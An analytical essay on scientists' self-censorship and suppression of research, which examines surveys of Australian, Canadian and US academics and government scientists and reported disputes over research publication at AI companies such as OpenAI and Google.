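Declining to comment for lack of expertise is not self-censorship, but a lack of expertise may not fully explain why the academics worried about going beyond what they knew. This worry surprised Driscoll and colleagues, because most respondents had not set a very demanding standard for commenting in public. A quarter thought it enough to have read several papers, reliable secondary sources or media reports. Some of those who feared being drawn beyond their expertise may have been afraid of looking foolish on air and harming their reputations.

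Fear of misrepresentation is easier to classify as self-censorship, since a distorted quotation can damage a scientist's standing. But the expected penalty comes from journalists and readers. Driscoll and colleagues recommend media training, which might help with this fear but would not help a scientist who is afraid of losing a grant.

Some government scientists were probably obeying rules while others were predicting a reaction, since a scientist banned from giving interviews and one who only expected her manager to disapprove could both have named senior management. The 49% of government staff who feared for their advancement are more likely to have been predicting a reaction, but the survey did not link specific reasons to specific instances of silence.

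Managers may themselves be responding to pressure from above. Saikkonen and Väliverronen (2022), in *The trickle-down of political and economic control*, interviewed ten Finnish environmental researchers in government science and described how outside political and economic pressure reaches individual researchers through their employer. A researcher may see only that a manager is cautious and not know whether the minister's office has said anything.

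Consultants depend on both an employer and its clients. One industry respondent had seen many companies develop "a secretive self-censorship approach" for fear of losing work. Other respondents faced legal restrictions. According to one, governments let companies treat environmental data as commercially confidential, so the experts who know most about a large mine or construction project are not allowed to discuss it. This kind of contractual suppression also occurs in some clinical trials.

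The research team itself provided the clearest example of anticipatory self-censorship when its members admitted in The Conversation that some of them censor themselves to avoid endangering government grants. They also said a colleague had declined to join the project for fear of losing funding and possibly employment. They mention no threat to this colleague, who seems to have expected a penalty for studying suppression.

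Some of the withheld information still gets out. A third of respondents (34%) had covertly provided information or comment because they were concerned about their own freedom to speak, and the share was similar in all three sectors. Driscoll et al. describe the recipients as colleagues with fewer constraints, but respondents were not asked who received the information, so some of it may have gone to journalists or campaigners. If a government ecologist keeps quiet but gives her results to an academic who publicises them, the public still gets the findings but loses the chance to question the person who knows the work best.

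### The case for message discipline

Sixty-two government scientists commented on whether policies requiring approval for public communications were reasonable; 31 said they were and 31 said they were not. Of those who found the policies reasonable, 42%, or about 13 people, said it was paramount for the agency to give a consistent message. One respondent pointed out that people may mistake an employee's private opinion for the organisation's position.

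Driscoll and colleagues add that an agency can influence policy only if ministers trust it. If its scientists release controversial information, ministers may think the scientists are playing politics or failing to serve the government, and the agency may become less effective. On this view, scientists may do more good by staying quiet in public so that ministers will listen to them in private.

The argument holds only if private advice is frank, and the survey gives reason to doubt that it always is. Most of the government staff who reported undue modification said it had affected internal communications. One wrote that ministers were not receiving full information because advisers were "massaging" it. If so, neither the public nor the minister gets the scientist's real judgement. Driscoll and colleagues also think that keeping to the minister's message can require an agency to hide the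 effects of environmentally damaging policies.

A reasonable case for a single public message does not justify silencing people in their private lives. Of the 31 who found the policies unreasonable, 52% objected that they could not speak publicly even in a personal capacity. Australia's High Court has upheld the dismissal of a public servant for anonymously posting scathing criticism of government policy outside working hours. Driscoll and colleagues note that the ruling does not specifically forbid public servants from sharing scientific advice on social media, and that milder, more objective criticism may be permissible. But nobody has clearly defined what is allowed, so cautious scientists may say much less than they could.

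### Canada's federal scientists, 2013 and 2017

Canadian government scientists complained of similar restrictions under Stephen Harper, the Conservative prime minister from 2006 to 2015. In November 2007 the environment department began requiring its communications staff to coordinate every interview its scientists gave to the media. In June 2013 the scientists' union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), invited 15,398 members to complete an online survey, and 4,069 (26%) did. PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013) presented the results as evidence of widespread muzzling. In a reply quoted in Global News' *Government scientists feel muzzled according to union survey*, the government said, among other things, that Canada led the G7 in support for research at universities and colleges, which did not address the complaint.

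In 2015 the Liberals under Justin Trudeau won power after promising to let federal scientists speak. That November a minister declared that the scientists were free to talk to the media, and the following May the government withdrew the old communications policy. The union repeated its survey in May and June 2017, and 3,025 of the 16,377 members invited (18.5%) took part. The table compares the 2013 results with the 2017 results, which are from PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science*.

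| What federal scientists reported | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| They could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% | 53% |
| They could not publicly raise concerns about a harmful departmental decision without fear of censure or retaliation | 86% | 73% |
| Managers or press officers had stopped them answering a question from the public or media | 37% | 20% |
| They knew of cases in which their department had withheld information and left a misleading impression | 48% | 29% |

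None of these figures measures self-censorship. The first covers what scientists thought they were allowed to do, the second what they feared, the third acts of suppression and the fourth what they knew about. Driscoll and colleagues compare the 52% of Australian government respondents whose employer had banned them from communicating with the 90% in Canada, and conclude that bans were less common in Australia. Canada's 37% is a closer match for the 52%, because it counts scientists who were actually stopped. On that comparison the Australian figure is higher, although it covers whole careers instead of five years and comes from a self-selected sample.

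PIPSC gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for the 2013 survey, but this does not account for the three-quarters of invited members who did not answer. Depending on how they would have answered, the 37% figure could be anywhere from 10% to 83% among all invited members. The union was also campaigning on the issue, which may have encouraged members with complaints to take part.

The fall from 90% to 53% is large, and both questions were about the situation at the time of the survey. The fall from 37% to 20% is less convincing because the 2013 question covered the previous five years, while the 2017 question covered only the period since 2015, which gave managers less time to stop anyone.

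Fear of retaliation fell much less than the belief that speaking was forbidden. Some managers had apparently not changed their behaviour. One respondent said their director "seems to not have gotten the memo" and still told staff that they were not paid to have opinions. Scientists who had seen colleagues punished may also have doubted that the new freedom would last. But the two questions covered different kinds of speech. The new rules let scientists discuss their own research, while the question about retaliation concerned publicly objecting to a decision by their department. Many of the 73% may have understood correctly that the rules did not protect such objections.

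### The Canadian survey's 92%

Robertson, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Interference in Science*, surveyed environmental researchers across Canada, including academics, government scientists and people in industry. In August 2021 they circulated the questionnaire through scientific societies and emailed researchers who had published papers. They received 1,291 responses and analysed 741. Driscoll was on the team, and several questions reuse the Australian wording.

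The team's most striking result is that 92% of respondents had experienced at least some interference during their careers. The table lists this result with three narrower figures from the same survey. Two are reported in Weber (2023), *Scientists feel interference in research has lessened but still occurs*, and one in *Canadian scientists are still being muzzled and that risks undermining climate policy*, which members of the team wrote for The Conversation.

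| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Some interference at some point in their careers | 92% |
| Limiting their own communication with the public and policymakers for fear of a backlash or reduced career opportunities | Almost half |
| Restrictions on communicating their results to the public | 16% |
| Pressure to alter their conclusions in ways they were not comfortable with | 9% |

The 92% is ten times the 9% because the team defined interference very broadly. A companion paper on the same respondents, *Do environmental researchers from marginalized groups experience greater interference?* (Chu, Robertson and colleagues, 2023), lists 14 "sources of interference". Only five are external, such as managers and workplace policy. The other nine are the respondent's own fears and beliefs, including uncertainty about the limits of one's expertise and the belief that scientists should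 do no more than provide information. If agreeing with any of these nine was enough to count, the 92% could include scientists whom nobody had ever interfered with.

Interference also included losing funding. Robertson told Weber that not all of it was ill-intentioned, since a funder may reject a proposal that does not match its goals. Most researchers have probably had a grant application rejected, so a definition of interference that includes such rejections would cover nearly all of them.

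The experiences of the 9%, about 67 people, were much more serious. About a quarter of them said that someone had asked them to downplay environmental risks, and 18% said that someone had wanted their results to conform to existing policy. But 84% of the whole sample had never received a request for undue modification. The survey was open to self-selection, as both Canadian papers acknowledge, so the true rate could well be lower than 9%.

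In Australia about 21% of respondents reported undue modification, more than twice the Canadian figure. The difference may reflect who answered. Emailing published researchers is a good way to reach academics, and academics in the Australian survey rarely reported undue modification. If 80% of respondents were academics, 15% government staff and 5% industry staff, and each group reported it at its Australian rate, the overall figure would be only about 11%.

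Of these figures, the "almost half" comes closest to measuring self-censorship, but it combines fear of a public backlash with fear for one's career. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), Chu and colleagues' results imply an average of about 3.0 for the statements about fear of the media and 2.1 for those about losing funding, a job or promotion. The typical respondent thus disagreed that career fears constrained her. Australian academics likewise worried more about the media than about their funding.

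Fear and suppression varied between groups. Women feared the media more than men did (an average of 3.3 against 2.8), and respondents from racial minorities feared for their careers more than white respondents did (2.5 against 2.0). The largest gap in suppression was between respondents with a disability, 27% of whom reported undue modification of their work, and the others, of whom 8% did. Only 77 people with a disability gave a definite answer to that question, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Early-career researchers reported more serious consequences of interference than established researchers did.

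### After the integrity rules

The union's collective agreements, reached provisionally in December 2016, recognised federal scientists' right to speak about their research and required science departments to adopt integrity policies. In July 2018 the Government of Canada (2018) announced that departments with ten or more employees in research should have a policy by the end of that year. The Office of the Chief Science Advisor's *Updated Model Policy on Scientific Integrity* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of 2019. Most departments therefore had no such policy when the union ran its second survey, and the improvement it recorded by 2017 must have come mainly from the change of government and the earlier announcements.

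The evidence that the policies themselves helped is weaker. Respondents to Robertson's survey said that their ability to communicate had improved in recent years. Among those who knew about the policies, roughly half credited them with positive changes, while others thought the 2015 election had mattered more. These are impressions, and the survey has no earlier round to compare them with. The union ran more than one survey, but all of them were done before the policies took effect.

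The policies apply only to federal employees, so they don't protect academics or consultants, and Driscoll and colleagues point out that departments may still withhold research for "clear and compelling reasons". Some such reasons are good, such as keeping collectors from finding a rare orchid, but the phrase could also be used to justify political ones. Many of the Canadian researchers said that interference continued in subtler forms, through limits on the environmental questions they could study and the funding they could get, and many of them blamed private industry.

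## Psychology professors and the conclusions they keep to themselves

Psychology professors in the United States seem to fear one another more than they fear their employers. In a survey from late 2021, they thought that stating their beliefs openly was more likely to get them ostracized, called names or attacked on social media than fired. On most of the survey's controversial questions, those who believed the less acceptable answer were more reluctant to discuss it.

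### Ten taboo conclusions

Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues began the survey reported in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024) by interviewing 41 scholars with doctorates in psychology or related fields about which research conclusions were taboo. Most answers concerned genetic or evolutionary explanations for differences between groups, especially where women do worse than men or Black people do worse than white people. The team turned the answers into ten statements, chosen for variety as well as for how often they came up, and emailed the survey to 4,603 psychology professors at 133 leading universities. Of these, 470 (10%) answered at least some of the questions.

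The professors used sliding scales from 0 to 100 to rate how confident they were that each statement was true, how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it if the topic came up in a professional setting such as a conference, and how strongly they would discourage scholars from testing it. The table gives the average ratings, with the statements paraphrased.

| Statement | Confidence that it is true | Reluctance to share beliefs | Wish to discourage research |
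|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually coercive behaviour probably evolved because it benefited some men | 53 | 50 | 18 |
| Social influence sometimes produces transgender identity | 54 | 47 | 11 |
| Racial bias is not the main cause of higher crime rates among Black than white Americans | 47 | 44 | 7 |
| Biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people | 66 | 43 | 9 |
| Academia discriminates against Black people | 59 | 42 | 6 |
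| Genes explain at least 10% of the variance in race differences in intelligence scores | 29 | 40 | 23 |
| Gender bias is not the main reason for the shortage of women in science and engineering | 45 | 38 | 9 |
| The social sciences discriminate against conservatives | 52 | 35 | 6 |
| Men and women differ psychologically because of evolution | 66 | 34 | 9 |
| Demographic diversity often makes workplaces perform worse | 21 | 26 | 9 |

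For every statement, some respondents were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. The standard deviations for belief ranged from 24 to 32, compared with 29 for answers spread evenly along the scale, so opinion on most statements was very scattered. Clark and colleagues conclude that there is little or no scientific consensus on these questions. That goes too far for the statements about genes and workplace diversity, which most respondents seem to have doubted. The survey also counted a memory researcher's guess about the causes of crime as much as the view of somebody who studies crime, so it did not measure consensus among specialists.

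Clark and colleagues call the second rating self-censorship, but it measures how reluctant professors would feel to speak in an imagined conversation, not whether they would stay silent. A professor who would feel very reluctant but speak anyway gets a high score, as does one who is reluctant only because she knows little about crime statistics.

The main result is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares people with different beliefs. On nine of the ten statements, professors who were more confident that the statement was true were more reluctant to share their views. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in belief account for 2% to 25% of the variation in reluctance, so many professors could still depart from the pattern.

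The exception was the statement that academia discriminates against Black people. The correlation was −0.56, so professors who doubted the statement were more reluctant to share their views. If the relationship is linear, the published averages imply a reluctance of about 81 among professors certain that no such discrimination exists and about 15 among those certain that it does. Only two interviewees had nominated this statement, and Clark and colleagues suggest that the real taboo is denying it.

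### How silence distorts visible opinion

Suppose 100 professors are split evenly over a conclusion, and 40% of the believers and 80% of the disbelievers are willing to speak. A newcomer to the field would hear from 20 believers and 40 disbelievers. Believers would seem to make up a third of the profession when they are half of it.

More generally, let b be the true share of believers, s the share of believers who speak and d the share of disbelievers who speak. The share of believers among the people who speak is

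visible share = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × d).

With the same speaking rates of 40% and 80%, the formula gives these results:

| True share of believers | Share among those who speak |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 67% |

Believers would have to make up two-thirds of the field to look as numerous as their opponents. The visible split depends only on the actual split and the ratio between the two speaking rates, so the correlation between belief and reluctance matters more here than the average level of reluctance. If 10% of believers and 20% of disbelievers spoke in an evenly split field, the newcomer would hear far fewer opinions, but believers would still look like a third of the field. If both sides were equally quiet, the visible split would be accurate.

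The distortion can reinforce itself. If believers conclude that they are isolated because they appear to be only a third of the field, and the share of them who speak drops to 30%, their apparent share of the field falls to 27%. Nobody knows the real speaking rates, and they can't be calculated from the survey's sliding scale, because a reluctance score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of silence. The distortion also doesn't make believers more likely to be right, and believers who are 20% of a field but appear to be 11% are still a small minority.

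### Fear of colleagues

Clark and colleagues also asked professors how much they would feel at risk of nine penalties if they shared their views on these topics openly. On a scale from 0 (no risk) to 100 (very high risk), the average rating was 64 for attacks on social media, 55 for ostracism by peers, and 53 for stigma or name-calling. It was 45 for damage to their careers, 32 for disciplinary action, and 18 for dismissal.

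Funders hardly appear in these answers, partly because the question listed lost grants as only one example of career damage, along with bias in publishing, promotion, awards and invitations to speak. Peers also influence many of those decisions. Cory Clark, who led the survey, told Undark in *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* that almost everything a scientist wants to achieve depends on other scientists' good opinion. A psychologist who worries about losing a grant may therefore be thinking of the colleagues who will review her application.

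Some of the team's claims about fear depend on a very low threshold. They write that a majority of professors hold beliefs that would increase their risk of dismissal if others found out, because only 40% put that risk at exactly zero. A professor who moved the slider to 2 therefore counts toward that majority.

Tenure, which makes a professor hard to dismiss, made almost no difference. Reluctance across all ten statements averaged 40.0 among the 312 respondents who probably had tenure, judging by their rank, and 40.6 among the 107 others. The margin of error is about six points either way, so tenure might still have a modest effect. Clark and colleagues suggest that tenure does not embolden professors because the penalties they fear most are social, and tenure does not protect them from those.

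Clark told Undark that older scholars censor themselves more, and tenured professors tend to be older. Tenure may make people bolder than the comparison suggests, because the comparison did not adjust for age or the views that go with it.

A larger survey, Honeycutt's *Silence in the Classroom* (2024), found that tenure did matter. It covered academics in many disciplines and was conducted for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a group that campaigns for free speech at US universities. In every professional setting in the questionnaire, academics without tenure were more likely to expect to censor themselves. Many of them may have been on short contracts with no prospect of tenure. Clark and colleagues suspect that the important divide may be between such people and everyone on the tenure track.

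About 21% of Honeycutt's respondents said that other faculty on their campus had pressured them, at least rarely, to avoid researching controversial topics, and 15% said the same of their college's administration. In both cases, most answered "never".

The psychologists' fear of one another is hard to reconcile with the responses they said they would support if a scholar offered a genetic or evolutionary explanation for race or gender gaps. Their average support was 93 out of 100 for ordinary scientific criticism, but only 15 for ostracism, 11 for shaming on social media and 6 for firing. They also felt more contempt than admiration for peers who petition journals to retract papers on moral grounds.

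The survey cannot show whether professors' fear is mistaken. They may overestimate their colleagues' hostility, but even a small minority can do a lot of damage. If 5% of the 400 people at a conference would denounce a speaker online, she faces 20 attackers, even if the other 380 disapprove of them. People outside the profession may also join in.

### Who answered and what they read

Because 90% of the invited professors did not respond, the non-response bounds on any percentage from this survey are very wide. Correlations are harder to distort, but the survey could still exaggerate the link between belief and reluctance if believers who felt silenced were keen to answer and those who spoke freely saw no reason to bother. Clark and colleagues worry more about the opposite error, in which the most frightened believers ignored the invitation or skipped questions.

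The researchers compared their respondents with 300 randomly selected professors from the group they had invited, and with four other samples. The respondents were very similar to these groups in age, gender, academic position and politics. Like the weighting in the Dutch survey, this comparison cannot show whether frightened or confident people were overrepresented. A prize draw for a hundred $100 gift cards may have helped by attracting people with no grievance.

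The introduction to the questionnaire is a more serious problem. Just before rating their reluctance, professors read that their peers had nominated the ten conclusions as taboo. Someone who had never hesitated to say that sex is binary for most people might have started to hesitate after reading this. The introduction may therefore have raised the reluctance scores, particularly among professors who believed the conclusions.

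The statements can be read in different ways. A single case would make it true that transgender identity is "sometimes" the product of social influence, yet average confidence was only 54. Some professors probably judged the literal words, while others judged the broader position they associated with them. The word "often" in the statement about diversity and performance is just as vague. Clark and colleagues admit that the phrasing is imperfect. Some of the disagreement they found may therefore be about what the statements mean.

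Eleven of the 13 researchers also signed a 2023 paper that warned about academic censorship, and one worked for FIRE. They did not register their analysis in advance, though they say they had no agreed hypotheses. They published the questionnaire and the main ratings, so critics can recalculate the central correlations. However, they removed the data on age, gender and politics to protect respondents, so outsiders cannot recalculate the results that depend on those data.

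### Evidence or politics

The strength of the evidence alone is a poor explanation for the pattern of silence in the survey, although some professors may keep quiet about a belief because they know specialists could refute it. If that were the only reason, the survey's main result would be less troubling. Professors were more reluctant to discuss sexual coercion, on which they were evenly divided, than workplace diversity, where most leaned towards disbelief. Doubting that Black people face discrimination was associated with silence, as was belief in most of the other statements.

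More conservative professors were more reluctant to speak about all ten statements, even after Clark and colleagues controlled for age and gender. "Conservative" is relative here, since 93% of respondents placed themselves at or left of the midpoint of the political scale. More conservative professors were also more likely to believe nine of the statements and to doubt the one about discrimination against Black people.

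Professors' beliefs about taboo conclusions overlap so much with their politics that it is unclear which of the two keeps them silent. A centrist may hesitate to discuss sex differences because of what she believes about them, or because she expects colleagues to distrust anything a centrist says about them. The main analyses of professors' reluctance to share their views include politics, age and gender but not belief. Adding belief would show whether liberals and conservatives who accept the same taboo conclusion are equally reluctant to share it.

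### Censoring others with good intentions

Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* that scientists often censor one another to protect people, which could explain the pressure these professors feel. They define scientific censorship as action meant to keep an idea from an audience for reasons other than poor scientific quality. "Hard" censorship uses formal power, as when a journal retracts a paper. "Soft" censorship uses social punishment or the threat of it.

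According to the paper, scientists censor research mainly to protect their own reputations, their colleagues and society. A supervisor might protect a student, for example, by steering them away from a risky topic. Protecting society means keeping back findings that might encourage prejudice, especially against groups that have suffered discrimination. Only this last motive is prosocial in the paper's sense, so the paper's title gives it more prominence than the argument does.

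Self-protection and concern for others can also combine. Suppose that Leila, a psychologist, shelves a sound finding about an ethnic minority solely because she thinks it would hurt them. This would be self-censorship under the 2023 paper's definition, because she has chosen not to share a controversial idea of her own, but not under the stricter definition, because she is not avoiding a penalty. It would meet the stricter definition if she shelved the finding out of fear that colleagues would shun her, even if their motive was prosocial concern for the minority.

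The paper cites a 1948 survey in which 17% of male and 25% of female psychologists wanted to censor Alfred Kinsey's research on sex, some of them to protect the young and suggestible. It also cites FIRE's count of 486 campaigns between 2000 and June 2023 to punish academics for their teaching or scholarship. In 64 of these, scholars targeted a peer over scholarship, and nearly all 64 involved concerns about harm. The paper also cites a 2022 statement by the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* that it might reject or retract work that could undermine the dignity of human groups.

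This evidence shows that people often give harm as their reason, but not that concern about harm motivates them. A scientist who wants to block a rival's paper would also have reason to say that it endangers someone. The 486 campaigns are few for a profession with about half a million full-time members in the United States, though each may frighten many people who were never its targets.

The paper describes an experiment by Stephen Ceci and colleagues that better exposes a double standard. University ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but did not apply them consistently. Clark, Jussim and colleagues recommend similar audits of journals, using manuscripts with the same methods but opposite results. They also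 ask journals to publish their reviews of rejected papers.

### The criticism and the case for restraint

Two critics, Darlow and Gray, responded with a letter to the journal. In *Reply to Darlow and Gray*, Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024) say the critics accused the paper of suggesting that the growing number of women and people from diverse backgrounds in universities had increased censorship. They answer that explaining a trend is not the same as blaming people for it, and that the paper made no claim about people from diverse backgrounds. However, the paper had listed the growing proportion of women in science as a possible reason for an increase in censorship, so the critics had some basis for their complaint about women.

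The critics also pointed out that a New Zealand survey in the paper had a very low response rate. In that survey, 53% of academics said they were not free to state controversial opinions. The reply concedes that the true percentage could be higher or lower.

Darlow and Gray mainly proposed that researchers involve the communities they study, which they argued would prevent harm and make censorship unnecessary. The reply calls this impractical as a universal rule and offers the economist Roland Fryer as a counterexample. Fryer, who is Black and grew up poor, found no racial difference in police shootings, and colleagues warned him that publishing the result would ruin his career. The example illustrates soft censorship well, but it does not really answer the proposal, because sharing a background with the people in a study is different from involving them in it.

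al-Gharbi (2023), one of the paper's authors, added to his online announcement of the paper that the critic had "modeled the very phenomenon the paper highlighted". This is unfair if it means that the letter was itself censorship. Darlow and Gray argued for restraint openly and kept nobody's work from an audience.

Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers, welcomed the call for transparency. But he told Inside Higher Ed that people sometimes reflexively describe criticism or retraction of a deeply flawed paper as censorship. The two can be hard to separate, because moral objections may draw attention to a paper whose data really are poor. In 2020, for example, Clark and several colleagues withdrew a paper on religiosity, crime and IQ that critics had accused of feeding a racist narrative. They cited problems with the crime and IQ data.

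John Slattery, who directs an ethics centre at Duquesne University, objected to the paper's emphasis on how little anyone knows about harm. He told Inside Higher Ed that thousands of articles in good journals had led to real harm, and pointed to eugenics. The people harmed by such work are rarely the ones who wrote it, and a correction may come too late to help them.

This gives scientists a reasonable case for restraint, because the worse the consequences of an error, the more evidence they should want before announcing a result. If Leila's finding rests on one small sample, she has good reason to repeat the study before publishing, even if she would have published an equally weak finding about reaction times straight away. But the same rule has to apply to reassuring results, since a mistaken reassurance can also hurt people, for example by directing money to a programme that does not help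 them. A scientist who demands extra evidence only for unwelcome results is applying the double standard that Ceci found.

Clark told Undark that restraint could be laudable if scientists could predict harm accurately, but she doubts that they can. Her co-authors disagreed about whether censorship is ever the best option. According to the paper, it may be reasonable to consider the danger before publishing work that makes nuclear war or pandemics more likely. Stewart-Williams, another of its authors, thinks censorship in science very likely does much more harm than good.

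The psychology professors were also divided on how certain harm should be before anyone suppresses a finding. Forty-two percent said nobody should ever suppress social science, 34% would allow it only with evidence that the harm could not be avoided in any other way, and 18% would require clear evidence of harm. Most therefore accepted suppression in principle, but few would accept it on suspicion alone.

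### The surveys of 1955 and 2024

People who complain that academics have become more fearful often compare the present with the 1950s, when politicians hunted for communists in American universities. In spring 1955, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleague Wagner Thielens had interviewers ask 2,451 social scientists about the effects. Asked whether they had toned down anything they had written lately for fear of causing too much controversy, 9% said yes. Honeycutt repeated the question for FIRE in spring 2024, and 35% said yes.

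FIRE (2024) emphasized this difference in a campaigning article, writing that self-censorship was "four times worse than it was at the height of the McCarthy era" and dating the earlier survey to 1954. But the interviews took place in 1955, after the Senate had censured Joseph McCarthy. Honeycutt's report more accurately describes the period as the end of the era.

The surveys have little in common beyond the wording of the question. *Paul Lazarsfeld and the Limited Effect of McCarthyism on the Academic Mind* (Tiede, 2022) is the source for the details of the older survey.

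| | 1955 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 2,451 social scientists | 6,269 academics, about a quarter of them social scientists |
| Where they worked | 165 colleges and universities | 55 universities, including many elite and flagship ones |
| How they answered | Interview in person | Online questionnaire |
| Who paid | The Fund for the Republic, created to defend freedom of thought | FIRE |
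| Toned down recent writing | 9% | 35% |

FIRE invited 112,510 academics, and 5.6% took part. A fifth of the participants skipped this question, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 2% to 97%. A fairer comparison would also use only the 1,593 social scientists in the 2024 sample.

The change in method could account for some of the increase. Professors can admit caution more safely on an online form than they could in 1955, when they were interviewed in person and legislators were asking academics about their own and their friends' politics. Lazarsfeld and Thielens thought the climate so tense that they avoided direct questions about left-wing views. The 1955 survey also could not include people who had already lost their posts.

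In 1955, "anything you have written" meant articles, books, letters and perhaps lecture notes. In 2024 it also included emails and social media posts, which many academics write every day and which can reach a hostile audience within minutes. Someone who had softened one post could truthfully answer yes, even if she had never softened a paper.

For Honeycutt's more specific questions, respondents read a definition of self-censorship that required a feared penalty, then said how likely they were to censor themselves in various settings. The share who answered "likely" or higher was 56% for email, social media and other online settings, 27% for academic publications and 20% for the choice of research topics. Like the Australian ecologists, academics seem to guard their public remarks more than their papers. However, respondents were predicting their own behaviour, not reporting what they had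 done.

The 9% also understates how anxious academics were in 1955. Lazarsfeld and Thielens used seven questions about worries and precautions to class about half of the social scientists as neither worried nor cautious, a third as worried but not cautious, and a sixth as both. Tiede reports that two eminent reviewers disagreed about whether these results meant the profession was intimidated. Lazarsfeld later thought it would have been better to study how well university managers protected their staff from attack.

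FIRE has an interest in alarming numbers because it sues universities, offers legal help to academics and used the report to promote its own policies. That interest does not invalidate its survey. Honeycutt published the wording and full results, a university ethics board approved the methods, and FIRE says that no donor took part. Honeycutt also co-wrote the 2023 paper on censorship, so the evidence about psychologists and FIRE's evidence come from overlapping groups of researchers.

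Two comparisons by other researchers also point to more anxiety than in 1955. Neil Gross, a sociologist then at Harvard, found that about a third of social scientists felt their academic freedom was under threat, compared with a fifth in 1955, according to History News Network's *Sociologists more worried today about academic freedom than in McCarthy era*. That increase is much smaller than the fourfold one FIRE found. The second survey, described in NORC's *National Study of Faculty Attitudes Toward Academic Freedom*, was modeled on the 1955 study. Its sponsors were an association of colleges and the American Association of University Professors, which has a history of defending academic freedom. More than a third of respondents perceived a recent decline in their academic freedom, and NORC reports that three in five had refrained from raising politically divisive topics with colleagues,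 though in casual conversation that may be only tact.

The political direction of the fear has changed since the 1950s. In 1955 the professors most willing to tolerate communists on campus were the most apprehensive. Such tolerance was much more common among social scientists than among the public, so they had less to fear from colleagues than from legislators and other outsiders. In 2024, 55% of conservative academics said they at least occasionally hid their political beliefs from other faculty to keep their jobs, compared with 17% of liberals. Conservatives were a minority in their departments, and colleagues could punish them without outside help. Both the psychology survey and FIRE's came before the federal actions of 2025, when many political scientists, most of whom are not conservatives, also began to report holding back.

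## Researchers employed by AI companies

An AI company can pay a researcher's salary, fund her work, control the data she uses and decide whether her paper is published. Much of her wealth may also be in the company's shares. Surveys of ecologists and Canadian federal scientists have covered pressure from employers, but nobody seems to have published a similar survey of researchers at AI companies. The evidence comes from press reports, resignation statements and public disputes, and most of it concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

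### OpenAI's economic research team

Four anonymous sources told Wired for a December 2025 report that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do. The company employs economists to study how people use its products and how AI is affecting jobs. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. Wired's sources said he told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was caught between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other team member had also left in the months before the report, according to eWeek's summary of it, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

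Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's complaints in an internal message, which Wired also described. Kwon argued that because OpenAI was releasing AI as well as studying it, the company should build solutions and not only point out problems. He did not want it to avoid hard subjects. A spokesperson said the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits.

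Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an opinion essay that The New York Times published on 30 April, made more specific claims. The social scientist Kyle Saunders goes through them in a commentary (Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*). Several people told Sun, on condition of anonymity, that Chris Lehane, who joined OpenAI in 2024 and handles its political affairs, had stopped or sidelined research on five subjects:

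- the environmental impact of AI
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between urban and rural use
- how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts.

Lehane told Sun on the record that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". Lehane did not deny that some research had lost priority, according to Saunders.

| Claim | Who made it | What it describes |
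|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about economic harm | Four anonymous sources, to Wired | Suppression, if the company held back finished work |
| The team risked becoming an "advocacy arm" | Cunningham, in a message that sources described | A judgement about the team's role |
| Lehane stopped or sidelined five lines of research | Anonymous sources, to Sun | Suppression |
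| OpenAI will not release findings about a problem until it has a solution | Anonymous sources, to Sun | Suppression, and a reason for others to censor themselves |
| OpenAI prefers "applied" research | Lehane, on the record | A research priority |

None of these claims is about an economist who dropped a topic before anyone objected. If Lehane stopped a study, the people working on it were obeying their employer. But a rule against publicising problems without solutions would give their colleagues a reason to censor themselves. Suppose an economist suspects that ChatGPT steers young women away from engineering. She knows the company has no remedy to announce, and she expects managers to think less of her for raising the subject, so she proposes a study of small businesses instead. That would be anticipatory self-censorship, and it would leave no cancelled project for a journalist to hear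 about.

Wired and Sun may share some sources, so the second report does not necessarily confirm the first. The statements by Kwon and Lehane are useful because neither man was a disgruntled employee. Both wanted research that leads to solutions, which makes the anonymous sources' account of the rule more believable, although the rule they describe is much stricter than anything either man is known to have said.

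It is also unclear how far the five projects had got. Saunders writes that OpenAI started and then dropped the study of men's and women's use, but he takes Sun's reporting to suggest that the company produced long-run forecasts and did not publish them. On that account, only the forecasts would be withheld findings. He also concedes that reasonable researchers could think such forecasts premature for a three-year-old technology.

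OpenAI has published on some of these subjects. In September 2025 it released a large study of ChatGPT use, co-authored by Cunningham, which reported that the early gap between men and women had narrowed sharply. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, published in April 2026, warned against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. It put only 18% of US jobs at relatively higher risk in the near term, and found that even these were more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to disappear, according to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*. So the company does not forbid all discussion of job losses. However, both publications contained fairly reassuring results, and Wired's sources had complained about what happened to less reassuring ones.

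### Paper reviews at Google and legal advice at Meta

Google had a similar dispute in 2020, when it added a review for papers on "sensitive topics". In December, Reuters reported that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, reviewers had asked authors not to show Google's technology in a negative light. A manager told one group of researchers to "strike a positive tone" in their paper.

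Editing of that kind is suppression. The duty to consult could have had a larger effect because it applied before the research began. Scientists could have avoided an argument with the lawyers by choosing another subject, and then there would have been no draft to edit.

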